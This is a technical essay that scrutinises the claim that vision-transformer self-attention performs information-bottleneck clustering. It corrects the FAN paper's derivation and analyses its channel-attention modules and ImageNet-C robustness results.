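The IB groups inputs by what they predict, but tokens are points in space, and we want to group those that lie near each other. *Geometric Clustering using the Information Bottleneck method* (Still, Bialek and Bottou, 2003) was the first attempt to get such a grouping from the IB. It takes the index of a data point as the input and its location as the target, so a good cluster label reveals roughly where its points are. It sets $p(\mathbf{x}\mid i)$ to a spike of zero width at the observed location $\mathbf{x}_i$.

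With spikes, the distance between points has no effect. Suppose points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line are sorted into two pairs. Pairing 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 uses one bit and provides one bit about location, and so does pairing 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. Relabelling the locations does not change mutual information, so the problem has a vast number of equally good solutions, as Still and colleagues recognised. They proposed choosing among them by starting the loop from smooth Gaussian clusters, and reported that it then behaves like k-means, the standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

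Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, argue that Still and colleagues' 2003 result does not follow. The KL divergence between spikes at different places is infinite, so the true IB solution would put every point in its own cluster. The 2003 derivation avoids this with a step that holds only at the data points, since the spikes are zero everywhere else. Still and colleagues treated the step as holding throughout space, which turned the spikes back into smooth hills around the cluster centres. These are the same centres k-means uses, so the resulting algorithm resembles k-means. On data from four Gaussian clusters, it found the best solution from up to 100% of its random starts, against 75.8% for ordinary k-means, but Strouse and Schwab do not consider it an IB algorithm.

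Their own remedy is to blur each point:

$$p(\mathbf{x}\mid i)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\|^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

Blurring makes nearby points overlap. The divergence between two blurred points is their squared distance divided by $2s^2$, so with $s=1$ it is 0.5 between the points at 0 and 1 and 50 between those at 0 and 10. With a larger $s$, points farther apart count as near. On a data set with three clusters, two of them close together, Strouse and Schwab's method returned three clusters at $s=2$ and two at $s=8$. The analyst defines distance by choosing the blur, and the IB only trades it off against compression.

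Strouse and Schwab also replace $I(X;Z)$ by the entropy of the cluster labels, because the ordinary IB tends to use every cluster it is offered while the altered version prefers few. Each point then goes wholly to one cluster, the one with the largest value of

$$\log q(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(\mathbf{x}\mid i)\,\|\,q(\mathbf{x}\mid c)\,].$$

This score contains $\log q(c)$, whereas the ordinary IB solution contains $q(c)$ multiplied by an exponential. Zhou and colleagues also use the logarithm in their proof, but they put it in the wrong place.

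### The proposition, line by line

Zhou and colleagues' proposition is that, "under mild assumptions", the iterative step for the IB objective is

$$\mathbf{z}_c=\frac{1}{n\det\Sigma}\,\log\frac{n_c}{n}\,\sum_i s_{ic}\,\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad s_{ic}=\frac{\exp(2\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(2\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c'})} .$$

The $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the $n$ tokens entering the layer, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the old centre of cluster $c$, $n_c$ is the number of tokens in that cluster, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all clusters. The layer outputs the new centres $\mathbf{z}_c$. There are as many clusters as tokens. The exponentials look like a softmax over dot products, so the formula resembles self-attention. Except where a source is named, the objections below come from algebra on the printed equations, which a reader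 can repeat, and not from a published critique.

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues state the IB principle backwards, as minimising the information that the features contain about the class labels and maximising what they contain about the raw input. The equation they go on to use has the right signs, so this mistake doesn't affect the proof. The lack of $\beta$ in the main text's equation matters more, because it amounts to setting $\beta=1$, where a constant output is already optimal. The appendix includes $\beta$ at the start but drops it while deriving the softmax. The factor 2 in the exponent and the bare $\det\Sigma$ are what the correct algebra gives for $\beta=2$.

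The introduction names class labels as the target, but the proposition uses a "clean code", the tokens as they would be without noise. The clean code is a weaker guide to what a classifier should discard. The exact colour of a dog's coat, for example, is part of the clean tokens, so preserving them favours keeping the colour, even though it may be irrelevant to the label "dog".

The clean code hardly appears in the proof. Zhou and colleagues give each token a Gaussian distribution of width $\epsilon$ around its observed position, as in Strouse and Schwab's blur. This can still be read as a statement about clean tokens, because if the noise is Gaussian and every clean position is equally likely beforehand, the clean token has exactly this distribution around the observed one. But then $\epsilon$ is the amount of noise, and the next step of the proof assumes that $\epsilon$ is "sufficiently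 small", so the result is derived for the case in which there is almost no noise to remove.

**Gaussian clusters.** The proof replaces the distribution of each cluster with a single Gaussian that has centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$. The real distribution of a cluster is a sum of the narrow Gaussians around its tokens, and when $\epsilon$ is small these are close to the spikes of 2003. If the tokens lie much further apart than $\epsilon$, the exact update becomes

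$$q_{\text{new}}(c\mid i)\;\propto\;q(c)^{1-\beta}\,q_{\text{old}}(c\mid i)^{\beta},$$

which contains no coordinates at all. At $\beta=2$ and with equal clusters, a token that leans towards some cluster leans further towards it, however far away that cluster is. The substitution of one broad Gaussian brings distance back in. It is reasonable if the tokens are so numerous that they fill each cluster densely, and Strouse and Schwab make their own comparison with Gaussian clusters in the limit of infinite data. A small vision transformer has 196 tokens in a space of 384 dimensions.

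The IB solution multiplies an exponential by the cluster's share, $q(c)$, but the proof multiplies it by $\log q(c)$. This mixes the ordinary IB solution with the score that Strouse and Schwab maximise. The logarithm of a share between 0 and 1 is never positive, so none of the weights in the proposition is positive, and $\mathbf{z}_c$ is minus a weighted sum of tokens. The logarithm also gives smaller clusters factors of greater magnitude, the reverse of the IB solution. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30, so the small cluster's factor is about 22 times as large in magnitude as the large cluster's. In the IB solution, it would be one ninth of the large cluster's.

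Zhou and colleagues absorb this factor into the value matrix and treat $n_c$ as learned. That would work if all clusters were the same size, since a learned matrix can flip a sign. But the factor depends on the output $c$, and a value matrix acts on every input token alike, so it cannot scale outputs differently. Cluster size in the IB also depends on the image, whereas learned weights are fixed after training.

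**The softmax.** The step from distances to dot products is sound. The squared distance between token and centre expands as

$$(\boldsymbol{\mu}_c-\mathbf{x}_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_c-\mathbf{x}_i)=\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}_c-2\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i .$$

Because the centres are assumed to be normalised, the first term equals 1 for every cluster. The last term involves only the token, so it is also the same for every cluster. Dividing by the sum over clusters cancels both terms and leaves only the dot product. The last term cancels only if the sum runs over clusters.

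A cluster's new centre should be the sum of its tokens, each weighted by its assignment to the cluster, divided by the total weight. Zhou and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens. If 196 tokens are spread evenly over 196 clusters, each cluster has a total weight of 1, so the printed formula makes its centre 196 times too short. A normalisation layer could correct the length, but the proof does not include one.

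With $q(c)$ restored, $\beta$ kept and the right divisor, the derivation gives

$$\mathbf{z}_c=\frac{\sum_i r_{ic}\,\mathbf{x}_i}{\sum_i r_{ic}},\qquad r_{ic}=\frac{q(c)\exp(\beta\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_{c'}q(c')\exp(\beta\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c'}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i)} .$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the standard update for the centres of a mixture of Gaussians, which is a valid clustering step but not self-attention.

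### Which index the softmax runs over

In self-attention, the softmax and the sum both run over the tokens being averaged. In the proposition as printed and in the repaired formula, each token's weights add up to one across the clusters, but the sum runs over tokens.

The difference is hard to see in the matrix form that Zhou and colleagues give, $\mathrm{Softmax}(Q^{\top}K/d)V$. Their queries are the tokens and their keys are the centres, so the score matrix has a row for each token and a column for each centre. Computing a new centre requires a sum down a column, whereas multiplying the matrix by $V$ sums along each row. The matrix formula is ordinary attention, but it does not follow from the previous line of their derivation.

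*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attention layer that uses the other normalisation to separate the objects in a scene. A small set of vectors called slots, seven in one experiment, starts from random values. A softmax over the slots divides each image feature among them, and each slot takes the mean of the features weighted by its shares. A small recurrent network then uses that mean to update the slot. Three rounds are standard. Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to soft k-means with a learned similarity and a learned update. Apart from those additions, and with equal cluster sizes, it is the repaired formula.

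Slot Attention finds objects, at least in simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from the slots and compared its grouping with the true one, ignoring the background. On CLEVR6, which contains computer-generated scenes of a few plain shapes, the agreement was 98.8%, compared with 60.4% when an MLP produced the slots. *QASA* (2026) describes the method as mainstream in research on object-centred representations, and notes that versions for real photographs reconstruct the features of a pretrained self-supervised network instead of pixels.

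The two normalisations treat a corrupted patch quite differently. In an example with two outputs, A and B, three tokens hold one number each: 10, 20 and 90. The 90 comes from a corrupted patch. The first token scores 2 with A and 0 with B, the second scores 0 with A and 2 with B, and the corrupted one matches neither, scoring −2 with both.

| Softmax runs over | Output | Weight on 10 | Weight on 20 | Weight on 90 | Result |
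|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens (self-attention) | A | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 12.4 |
| tokens (self-attention) | B | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 19.9 |
| outputs (Slot Attention) | A | 0.587 | 0.079 | 0.333 | 37.5 |
| outputs (Slot Attention) | B | 0.079 | 0.587 | 0.333 | 42.5 |

In the lower half, the damaged token has to divide itself between the outputs, and it gives each of them 0.5. Output A collects a total weight of 0.88 + 0.12 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the damaged token makes up a third of it. Self-attention almost ignores that token. (The proposition as printed, with equal clusters and $\det\Sigma=1$, gives −13.0 and −14.7.)

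If the damaged token's scores are 3 and 3 instead of −2 and −2, the lower half of the table does not change, because the token is still divided equally between the two clusters. In self-attention, its weight rises from 1.6% to 71% in both outputs. So self-attention can discard a bad patch or let it dominate, depending on the scores, whereas raising or lowering all of a token's scores by the same amount has no effect in the clustering version. Locatello and colleagues count it as an advantage that their softmax stops the layer from ignoring parts of the input. But a classifier that faces snow and sensor noise may need to ignore parts of the input, and the formula that the IB leads to cannot do this without a spare cluster to hold them.

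Transformer layers also repeat differently from IB steps. In the IB loop and in Slot Attention, the data points stay fixed while the centres move, and every round uses the same rule. A transformer replaces the tokens themselves at each layer, and each layer has its own learned weights, as well as an MLP and skip connections that the proof leaves out. Nothing guarantees that a stack of such layers lowers any single objective. Zhou and colleagues write only that the stack can "broadly" be regarded as a repetition of the IB step.

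### A version for channels

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose corresponding author is the first author of the FAN paper, describes the 2022 result as showing that self-attention is equivalent to iterative IB optimisation under Gaussian assumptions. It then extends the argument to channels, for a module that passes visual features to a robot's control network.

Each channel is now a data point, namely the list of its values over all the patches, and the clusters are groups of channels that respond in the same places. Their formulas differ from the older ones in several respects:

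| | Zhou and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Repaired derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for cluster $c$ | $\log q(c)$ | $q(c)$ | $q(c)$ |
| Divisor of the new centre | number of all points | weight of the cluster | weight of the cluster |
| $\beta$ in the exponent | missing | kept | kept |
| Factor $q(c)$ also in the normaliser | no | no | yes |
| Matrix form sums over | clusters | data points | data points |

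Fu and colleagues' softmax version is a consistent clustering step if all clusters are the same size. It normalises over clusters and sums over data points, so it corresponds to Slot Attention over channels. It does not correspond to XCiT's channel attention, where the softmax and the sum run over the same index.

Their main point concerns the choice between softmax and sigmoid. If each channel belongs to exactly one cluster, its probabilities must add up to one, and the result is a softmax. If each pairing of a channel with a cluster is a separate yes-or-no decision (an independent Bernoulli variable, like the toss of a biased coin), each pairing gets a probability of its own, and the result is a sigmoid:

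$$\sigma(\beta\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{c}_j-b).$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_j$ is channel $j$ and $b$ is a learned threshold, which Fu and colleagues introduce as the energy of the "off" state. They do not derive it from the IB, but one can. Suppose that "off" means belonging to a cluster of the same shape centred at zero. The IB solution with two states is then exactly this sigmoid, with

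$$b=\frac{\beta}{2}-\log\frac{q(\text{on})}{q(\text{off})}.$$

The drawback is that a separate two-state problem for every pair of channel and cluster replaces the single compression of the whole input. The objective that Fu and colleagues start from does not require these problems to be separate. The sigmoid comes from their assumption about the code.

Fu and colleagues explain the module's robustness by saying that a channel of pure sensor noise has little covariance with the others, so its gates close. That would be true with a large enough threshold $b$, but the module as they define it has no threshold. It applies the sigmoid to the covariance times a learned temperature, and the sigmoid of zero is one half, so an uncorrelated channel passes at half strength. Only a strongly negative covariance closes the gate. The module may still help, and Fu and colleagues report that it does on robot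 tasks, but its formula does not filter out uncorrelated channels. The sigmoid does avoid one difficulty of the token version, because its weights need not sum to one and so there is no need to choose which index to normalise over.

### What averaging explains

Self-attention as it stands in a vision transformer matches an older clustering method, mean shift, better than it matches the IB. Mean shift moves a point $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ to the weighted average of the data around it, with weights that fall off with distance:

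$$\boldsymbol{\xi}\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_j\exp(-\|\boldsymbol{\xi}-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2h^2)\,\mathbf{x}_j}{\sum_j\exp(-\|\boldsymbol{\xi}-\mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2h^2)} .$$

Repeated steps move the point toward where the data are densest. The softmax and the sum run over the same index here. If all the $\mathbf{x}_j$ have the same length, the squared lengths cancel and the weights become a softmax of the dot products $\boldsymbol{\xi}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j/h^2$. This is self-attention with identity projections and temperature $h^2$, the same rule that made the four vectors in the earlier example gather into pairs and then merge.

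The match is exact only in that simplified case. Trained query and key matrices change which tokens count as similar, and Pan and colleagues found that in late layers they often favour dissimilar ones. Mean shift also has no target and no $\beta$. It gives a reason to expect attention to form clusters, but not to expect that the detail it blurs is detail a classifier can do without.

Other objectives lead to the same formula. The modern continuous Hopfield network, a model of memory that recalls a stored pattern from a damaged copy, has the energy

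$$E(\boldsymbol{\xi})=\tfrac12\|\boldsymbol{\xi}\|^2-h^2\log\sum_j\exp(\boldsymbol{\xi}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j/h^2).$$

Setting the gradient of this energy to zero gives $\boldsymbol{\xi}=\sum_j\mathrm{softmax}_j(\boldsymbol{\xi}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j/h^2)\,\mathbf{x}_j$, whose right-hand side is one step of attention with the tokens as the stored patterns. When the patterns have equal length, the energy is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the density that mean shift climbs. A form of self-attention can also be derived from rate reduction, an objective based on the number of bits needed to encode a set of features, as an approximate gradient step that shortens the encoding. Because self-attention can be derived from several objectives, even a correct derivation from one of them is weak evidence that a trained network optimizes that objective.

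The similarity-weighted average offers a modest account of robustness. Suppose a clean token is equally likely to be any of $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ and is observed with Gaussian noise of variance $h^2$. The estimate of the clean token with the least expected squared error is then exactly the mean-shift average. The matrix formula of Zhou and colleagues also fits this reading. Its softmax assigns each token to the centres, and its sum replaces the token with the average of the centres it probably belongs to. In a real corrupted image, however, the reference tokens are noisy too, so the benefit depends on how many similar patches there are. If 25 patches of a lawn carry independent noise, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth of that in a single patch.

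If this account is right, attention should help most against noise that differs from patch to patch, and less against blur, since the average of blurred patches is still blurred. Zhou and colleagues' results partly agree. They compared a small vision transformer with a ResNet-50 that they had retrained with a matching recipe. The transformer was more accurate by 14 to 18 points on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise and by 9 to 11 points on motion, defocus and glass blur. But it also led by 17 points on snow and 18 on frost, which are not independent noise. Snow and frost cover some patches and leave others fairly clear, so the transformer might be ahead because it draws on the clear ones. But that would be using context, which requires attention between patches that do not look alike.

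## What are Fully Attentional Networks, and how robust are they?

The information bottleneck argument has gaps, but it led Zhou and colleagues to design the Fully Attentional Network (FAN), a vision transformer with attention over channels as well as tokens. In 2022, FAN made far fewer errors on ImageNet-C than other networks of its size. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because attention over channels was one of several changes, and the version of channel attention closest to the theory scored worst of the three that Zhou and colleagues tried.

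### From heads to channels

Zhou and colleagues observe that the attention heads in a transformer block tend to focus on different parts of an object. If each head is an information bottleneck, as their proposition claims, then a block with eight heads is a mixture of eight bottlenecks, each clustering the patches in its own way. In a photograph of a dog in falling snow, one head might pick out the dog and another the snowflakes, and the block has to combine their outputs.

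An ordinary transformer block combines the outputs of its attention heads with a learned matrix and the MLP, whose weights are the same for every image. Zhou and colleagues wanted weights that depend on the whole image rather than on one patch at a time. Each head's output occupies its own set of channels, so they chose to weight the channels.

The step from heads to channels is loose, because the new attention acts on the MLP's output, where no channel belongs to a single head.

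Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of heads while holding the total number of channels fixed. More heads made the network more robust, but each head then had fewer channels and clean accuracy fell. They judged 32 channels per head the best compromise, although their four network sizes use 48, 48, 56 and 48. The result fits the idea of a mixture of bottlenecks, but it fits the simpler averaging account equally well, since several different averages of similar patches should be more useful than one.

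### Covariance attention and FAN's gate

The first channel module is the covariance attention of XCiT, moved to a new place. Let $Z$ be the token table after self-attention, and let $A$ be the $d \times d$ matrix described earlier, which has a large entry wherever two channels are active at the same patches. The block computes

$$\mathrm{CA}(Z)=A\;\mathrm{MLP}(Z).$$

Zhou and colleagues expect a channel that correlates little with the others to drop out, which they think filters irrelevant features and sharpens the clusters of foreground and background tokens.

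Zhou and colleagues saw two drawbacks. The matrix $A$ is large, with 147,456 entries at 384 channels. The softmax also makes the channels compete, so a few receive most of the weight and the others contribute little. In their view, a strong channel should not reduce the importance of the rest.

Their replacement is FAN's channel gate, which they call efficient channel attention. It first averages all channels at each patch, which gives a "token prototype" $\bar{\mathbf z}$ with one number per patch. It then compares each channel with the prototype and turns the result into one gate per channel:

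$$\mathbf g=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{W'_Q\,\mathrm S(Z)\,\mathrm S(\bar{\mathbf z})^{\top}}{\sqrt n}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}=\mathbf g\odot\mathrm{MLP}(Z).$$

Here $\mathrm S$ is a softmax over the $n$ patches, and $\odot$ multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's gate. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of channels instead of quadratically. A channel gets a high gate if it is active in the same patches as the average channel.

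The released code restricts the gate to a narrower range than this formula does. In the port of that code in flowvision, a library of vision models, the softmax comes after the matrix $W'_Q$, so the sigmoid receives the dot product of two lists of positive weights that each sum to one over the patches. This product lies between 0 and 1, so the gate lies between 0.50 and 0.73 and cannot get close to zero.

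The feature map from the SE example shows how the two gates differ. Channel 1 has the values 4, 2, 0, 2; channel 2 has 1, 1, 0, 0; and channel 3 has 1, 1, 1, 1. With an identity matrix for $W'_Q$, the port's rule gives gates of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.56, whereas SE gave 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50. If the activity of channel 2 moves to the last two positions, its FAN gate falls from 0.57 to 0.56, so FAN's gate, unlike SE's, depends slightly on position.

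In a real network the response may be weaker still. Suppose an object covers 20 of the 196 patches, and a channel and the prototype both spread their weight evenly over exactly those patches. The dot product is 0.05 and the gate is 0.512. A channel that is active only outside the object gets 0.500, so the gate favours the object's channel by about 2.5%. For a larger difference, the channel and the prototype must both peak sharply at the same few patches. The port also multiplies all gates in a head by one learned number, which is the same for every image and doesn't change the ratios within the head. The printed formula doesn't have this limit, because its $W'_Q$ acts after the softmax and can enlarge the weights or flip their signs.

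Skip connections limit every kind of channel attention in these blocks. Setting a channel's gate to zero would remove only the MLP's update, so the channel would keep its old values, including any noise.

### Three families

Zhou and colleagues built three versions of the network:

- FAN-ViT keeps the plain transformer layout, with the same number of tokens and channels from the first block to the last. The small version, FAN-S, has 12 blocks of 384 channels. The large one, FAN-L, has 24 blocks of 480.
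- FAN-Swin uses Swin's windowed attention for the tokens and adds attention over channels.
- FAN-Hybrid begins with two stages of ConvNeXt blocks, which are convolutional, and continues with FAN blocks. Zhou and colleagues chose this order because their pictures showed clusters mainly in the later blocks, which suggested that the early ones extract local patterns.

The hybrid handles large images efficiently, so Zhou and colleagues used it for segmentation and detection.

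### What the new block added

The starting point was already a fairly robust network. A basic small ViT scored 63.5 mCE. Training it with the recipe from DeiT, a 2021 vision transformer, lowered the score to 57.1. That recipe relies on heavy data augmentation, such as blending two training images into one. A deeper, narrower layout with 22 million parameters lowered the score to 56.2.

Replacing the ordinary block with the FAN block lowered this ViT's mCE from 56.2 to 51.4 and that of Swin-T, the smallest standard Swin, from 59.6 to 54.5. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 58.1% to 61.7% in the ViT and from 55.4% to 59.4% in Swin-T. The two experiments probably used different modules, because the ViT figures all match those for covariance attention, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe FAN-Swin as using the gate.

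Part of the gain comes from higher overall accuracy. The ViT's clean accuracy rose from 79.9% to 81.3%, which would have raised its corrupted accuracy by about one point even if its retention rate had not changed. The other 2.6 points come from improved robustness. Zhou and colleagues report one number per network and no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences between networks mean little.

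They then compared three channel modules in the small FAN-ViT. The first row below is the plain transformer.

| Channel module | Memory (MB) | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 79.9% | 58.1% | 56.2 |
| Covariance attention | 235 | 81.3% | 61.7% | 51.4 |
| SE | 126 | 81.2% | 62.0% | 50.0 |
| FAN's gate | 127 | 82.5% | 64.6% | 47.7 |

If attention over channels helped by clustering them, covariance attention should do best, because it compares channels with one another. SE never compares two channels, yet it matched covariance attention on clean and corrupted accuracy, had a slightly lower mCE, and used about half the memory. FAN's gate does not cluster channels either, since it compares each one only with the average.

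A defender of the clustering account could reply that the softmax held covariance attention back. Zhou and colleagues do blame the softmax for wasting channels, and covariance attention with a sigmoid might have beaten SE, but they did not report that experiment. Without that result, all three modules improve on a plain transformer, but their ranking does not support the idea that clustering is the reason.

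The gate's lead over SE is larger, at 2.3 points of mCE, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the spatial information in the prototype. The gate's limited range in the port makes this doubtful. The port's gated block also normalises the MLP's output before applying the gates, while its SE block does not, and this extra normalisation layer could account for some of the lead.

### What else changed

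FAN-S has 28 million parameters, compared with the plain transformer's 22 million. This difference in size matters little by itself, because DeiT-B, a plain transformer with 89 million parameters, labels 62.7% of corrupted images correctly, while FAN-S labels 64.5%.

By a count from the port's code, FAN-S has about 28.1 million parameters, which is close to the published figure and about 6 million more than the plain transformer. Two class-attention layers at the end of the network account for about 3.5 million of the extra parameters. In these layers, the class token gathers information from the patches without changing the patch tokens. The matrix $W'_Q$ accounts for about 1.8 million. The remaining parameters are mostly in small convolutions, some of which turn the image into patches, where a plain ViT uses a single linear layer.

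Zhou and colleagues mention three of the additions in their appendix: the pair of class-attention layers, a learned scale on the output of each block that steadies training, and a depthwise convolution inside the MLP. The convolution slides a separate 3 by 3 filter over each channel and so mixes neighbouring patches. Zhou and colleagues say they add it "when comparing to other state-of-the-art methods", but the gated network in the ablation probably had it too, because the ablation's FAN-S has the same clean accuracy and mCE (82.5% and 47.7) as the FAN-S in that comparison. In the port, the SE block also contains the convolution.

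Zhou and colleagues do not report results for a FAN that lacks only the channel module, which would isolate the effect of channel attention. The gated FAN scores 8.5 points higher than the plain transformer. The SE version already gains 6.2 of those points, which may come as much from convolutions and class attention as from SE.

XCiT's blocks use covariance attention over channels and depthwise convolutions but no self-attention between patches, and the network ends with class-attention layers. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, XCiT-S12 scores 51.5 mCE with 26 million parameters, almost the same as the 51.4 of FAN-S with covariance attention. The two groups trained their networks separately, so this is only a rough, uncontrolled comparison, but XCiT does reach this level of robustness without the operation that is supposed to group the patches.

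### Scores at full size

These are the results of Zhou and colleagues for larger networks. All but the last trained only on the standard ImageNet set.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention rate | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-T-ViT | 7M | 79.2% | 57.5% | 73% | not reported |
| FAN-S-ViT | 28M | 82.5% | 64.5% | 78% | 47.7 |
| FAN-B-ViT | 54M | 83.6% | 67.0% | 80% | 44.4 |
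| FAN-L-ViT | 81M | 83.9% | 67.7% | 81% | 43.3 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77M | 84.3% | 68.3% | 81% | 43.0 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid, pretrained on ImageNet-22K | 77M | 86.5% | 73.6% | 85% | 35.8 |

The tiny FAN has a third of the parameters of the plain small transformer and comes within a point of it on corrupted images. Pretraining on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 categories, lowered the mCE of the large hybrid by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the drop from a plain small transformer to a gated FAN. The same pretraining lowered the small ViT's mCE by only two points and barely changed its retention rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore concluded that extra data does little against degradation, though their own large networks are an exception.

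The abstract reports 87.1% accuracy and 35.8 mCE, but these figures come from two different networks. The network with 35.8 mCE had 86.5% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution raised clean accuracy to 87.1% and gave an mCE of 36.0, a trivial difference.

A table of results by corruption lists 16 types instead of the standard 15. It leaves out zoom blur and elastic stretching and adds Gaussian blur, speckle noise and colour saturation. The added types also come from the benchmark's creators, since *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image models, counts 19 corruption types in the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The different list should not change the ranking, because every network is tested on the same corruptions. But readers cannot recompute the standard mCE from the table, and the 16 figures for FAN-S-ViT average 64.2%, not the reported 64.5%, so the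 reported average may use another list. The table also lists DeiT-B twice, at 62.7% and 59.7%, and almost every figure in the second entry matches the one for ViT-B, a different network.

The breakdown is still useful for seeing where the gains fall. These are averages over the four types in each family, for the plain small transformer and FAN-S-ViT:

| Family | Plain transformer | FAN-S-ViT | Gain (points) |
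|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 47.8% | 55.5% | 7.7 |
| Noise | 56.9% | 63.3% | 6.4 |
| Digital | 64.5% | 70.2% | 5.8 |
| Weather | 62.6% | 67.8% | 5.2 |

The new block helps most on blur, though the differences between corruption families are small. If it worked by removing noise that varies from patch to patch, it should help most on the noise family. It seems instead to improve the network generally. The one clear exception is frost, where FAN-S gains only half a point. At the next size, DeiT-B beats FAN-B on frost by 64.9% to 62.8%, although Zhou and colleagues state that FAN is stronger under all the corruptions.

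The robustness carries over to other tasks. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. They measured segmentation of street scenes by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The small hybrid scored 66.4, against 59.6 for SegFormer-B2, a transformer of similar size built for segmentation. In object detection, its mean average precision was 35.5, against 29.3 for Swin-T.

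The paper went through four online versions between April and November 2022. The ablation figures in the conference version and the last one match, and Zhou and colleagues did not correct the proof in the last one. They did revise their explanation of Swin's weakness, which they attributed to a separate information bottleneck inside each window in the conference version and to competition in the softmax in the later one. The softmax explanation does not depend on the bottleneck theory.

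### Training FAN on its own patch labels

If FAN's patches already group by object, they might serve as training labels. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), three of whom had worked on the first FAN paper, tried this in *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling*.

The method trains two networks in turn. The first, the labeler, learns to predict an image's class both from the class token and from the average of the patch tokens. Predicting from the average pushes the patch tokens to carry class information, so the trained labeler can assign a class to each patch. In a picture of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish, the patches labelled "tench" roughly cover the fish. Some patches that show only the man or the lake are also labelled "tench", but with low confidence, typically below 0.2, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 for correct ones.

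The second network, the student, learns from both the class label and the labeler's patch labels. The labeler sees images that are only flipped, rotated, sheared or shifted, while the student sees the same images with the full set of distortions. Zhao and colleagues also add random noise to the labeler's scores before picking each label, which often changes doubtful labels but not confident ones.

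With a labeler of the same size, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell modestly, from 47.8 to 47.3 for the small hybrid, from 45.2 to 43.6 for the base one and from 43.0 to 42.5 for the large one. A base-size labeler lowered the large student's mCE to 42.1, with 84.8% clean accuracy. The improvement was greater on two other test sets. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 46.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and from 53.2% to 56.6% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

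Zhao and colleagues credit FAN's grouping ability for the quality of the labels, and they tested this by substituting labels from NFNet-F6, a large convolutional network. The source made almost no difference for the small student, whose mCE was 46.9 with the convolutional labels and 46.8 with the best FAN labels. For the base and large students, FAN's labels were better by 1.7 and 1.1 points, and the convolutional labels did not help the large student. This is some evidence for FAN's patch labels, though not specifically for grouping, because labels from a network of the same family may simply be easier for the student to learn. The students also trained for 350 epochs, compared with 300 for the original FANs.

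### The best scores since

FAN no longer has the best mCE on ImageNet-C, and the networks that overtook it did so mainly through scale and pretraining. A leaderboard's page for *FAN L Hybrid+STL*, the large student just described, lists the best mCE as 28.2, from the largest DINOv2 network. That network has about 1.1 billion parameters and learned its features without labels. The score comes from a linear classifier trained on those frozen features. The same page still ranks FAN-L first on plain accuracy on corrupted images, at 73.6%, probably because later groups report only the mCE.

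The page also shows a score of 22 for EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, combined with a method called RPL. This score is not comparable with FAN's because RPL adapts the network to the corrupted test images, without using their labels, before the network is scored.

*DINOv3* (2025) tests the successor to DINOv2 on ImageNet-C, again by training a classifier on frozen features. DINOv3 had the best result of all the networks compared, including DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on captioned images. DINOv3 also separated objects best in the test by Adeli and colleagues, but it learned from far more images than FAN did, which could explain both results.

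## Is grouping the cause of the robustness?

Zhou and colleagues claim that vision transformers group image patches, that they lose less accuracy than most convolutional networks on corrupted images, and that the grouping causes the robustness. There is reasonable evidence that transformers group patches, at least by appearance and class, and that they are more robust than ResNets. The evidence that grouping causes the robustness is mainly two curves that fall together as the network gets deeper. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the later studies that altered attention changed only the grouping of patches in an image classifier and then measured the effect on ImageNet-C. The later studies do suggest the weaker claim that attention between patches can correct errors.

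### What a causal test would need

Transformers might group patches well and resist corruption without the grouping contributing to the robustness. Robustness could instead produce the grouping. If a network's early layers remove the effects of snow from the features, its later layers will group the patches much as they would for the clean photograph. The pictures of FAN's clusters on a snowy image fit this explanation equally well. A common cause, such as more training data, could also improve grouping and robustness separately.

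Researchers could score each network's groups against hand-drawn object masks and check whether the scores predict accuracy on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. A correlation across many networks would be useful evidence if the networks had the same accuracy on clean images. Otherwise, the two measures would rise together even if grouping had no effect on robustness, because better networks tend to do better at most things.

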